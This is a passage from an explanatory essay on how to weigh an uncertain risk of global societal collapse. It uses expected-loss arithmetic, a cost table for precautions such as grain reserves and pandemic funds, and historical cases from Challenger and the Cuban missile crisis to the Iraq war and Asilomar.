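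Survivorship bias is still a problem when researchers pick their cases from the survivors. In Thomas's example, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet, but would learn a lot by picking ten young people on the diet at random and seeing them all reach 100. Lists of states that omit the short-lived ones are like the first study. The world's 225-year record is like the second, since nobody chose this world from among many. The anthropic shadow hardly matters for the event in step 1 anyway, because billions of people would probably survive a halving of world output and could record it.

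### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Someone who trusts the 2,000-year record and rejects the second model would put the risk at about 2 per cent. Someone who gives the second model a little more weight than step 4 does would put it at 20. Many decisions come out the same either way. A precaution is worth paying for if

yearly risk × share of the risk it removes × size of the loss > yearly cost

World output is about $110 trillion a year, so losing half of it for ten years would cost $550 trillion, before counting any deaths. A 2 per cent risk of this over 75 years is 0.027 per cent a year, which makes the expected loss about $150 billion a year. A 20 per cent risk makes it about $1.6 trillion a year. The next table divides the rough cost of some precautions by these expected losses. The grain figure assumes that 100 million tonnes cost $200 a tonne to buy and a fifth of that each year to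 store and replace.

| Precaution | Extra cost a year | Share of the risk it must remove if the risk is 2% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encryption for US government systems | $0.7 billion | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| A grain reserve for 500 million people for a year | $4 billion | 3% | 0.2% |
| International funds for pandemic preparedness | $10.5 billion | 7% | 0.6% |
| Bostrom's monitoring device for everyone | $1.1 trillion | More than all of it | 67% |

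The first cost is the American government's 2024 estimate spread over ten years, and the third is the funding gap that the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022. The first three precautions would also help in ordinary bad years. Even someone who puts the chance of collapse at zero has reason to pay for the extra pandemic preparedness, because Covid-19 left world output some $3 trillion short in 2023, enough to fund it for nearly three centuries.

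Precautions also reduce risk only for as long as they last. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time inflates the value of prevention. If the 75-year risk is 15.5 per cent, a treaty that cuts the yearly risk by a tenth but lapses after ten years lowers the 75-year risk by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a permanent treaty.

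Societal collapse would be bad enough that even a small probability of it deserves attention. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Emergency rooms admit many patients with harmless chest pain so that they miss very few heart attacks, and criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones. As a warning, Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers worried about the cold. The managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle fleet flew 135 times and had two catastrophic failures.

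Taken to its extreme, Price's principle would forbid every launch, because someone can always describe a worse disaster. Price answers that expert judgement has to filter out the fanciful claims, and that the probabilities experts give for a disaster caused by AI are far from tiny. The principle also applies only to which risks to examine, and how much to spend on them still depends on the cost.

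Decisions are harder when reducing one risk means giving up something else of value. According to a history quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Kennedy's advisers split over such a decision during the Cuban missile crisis. The hawks wanted the option most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the one least likely to lead to nuclear war. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a secret deal over an air strike. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, so the risk the hawks were willing to take was larger than they thought.

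Overreaction can do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. In late 2001 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, reportedly said the government had to treat even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. According to the National Academies report, the fear that Iraq would help terrorists get such weapons was one of the main public arguments for the 2003 invasion. Investigators found no weapons stockpiles, and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war. In India, fear of overpopulation led officials to carry out more than 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77, many of them by force.

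Biologists gave up far less to handle an uncertain risk. In July 1974 a group called for a halt to some experiments that joined the DNA of different species, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. The following February they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and let most of the work resume after a pause of about seven months. A permanent ban would have prevented genetically engineered insulin, which reached patients in 1982, and most of the vaccines that saved millions of people from Covid-19.
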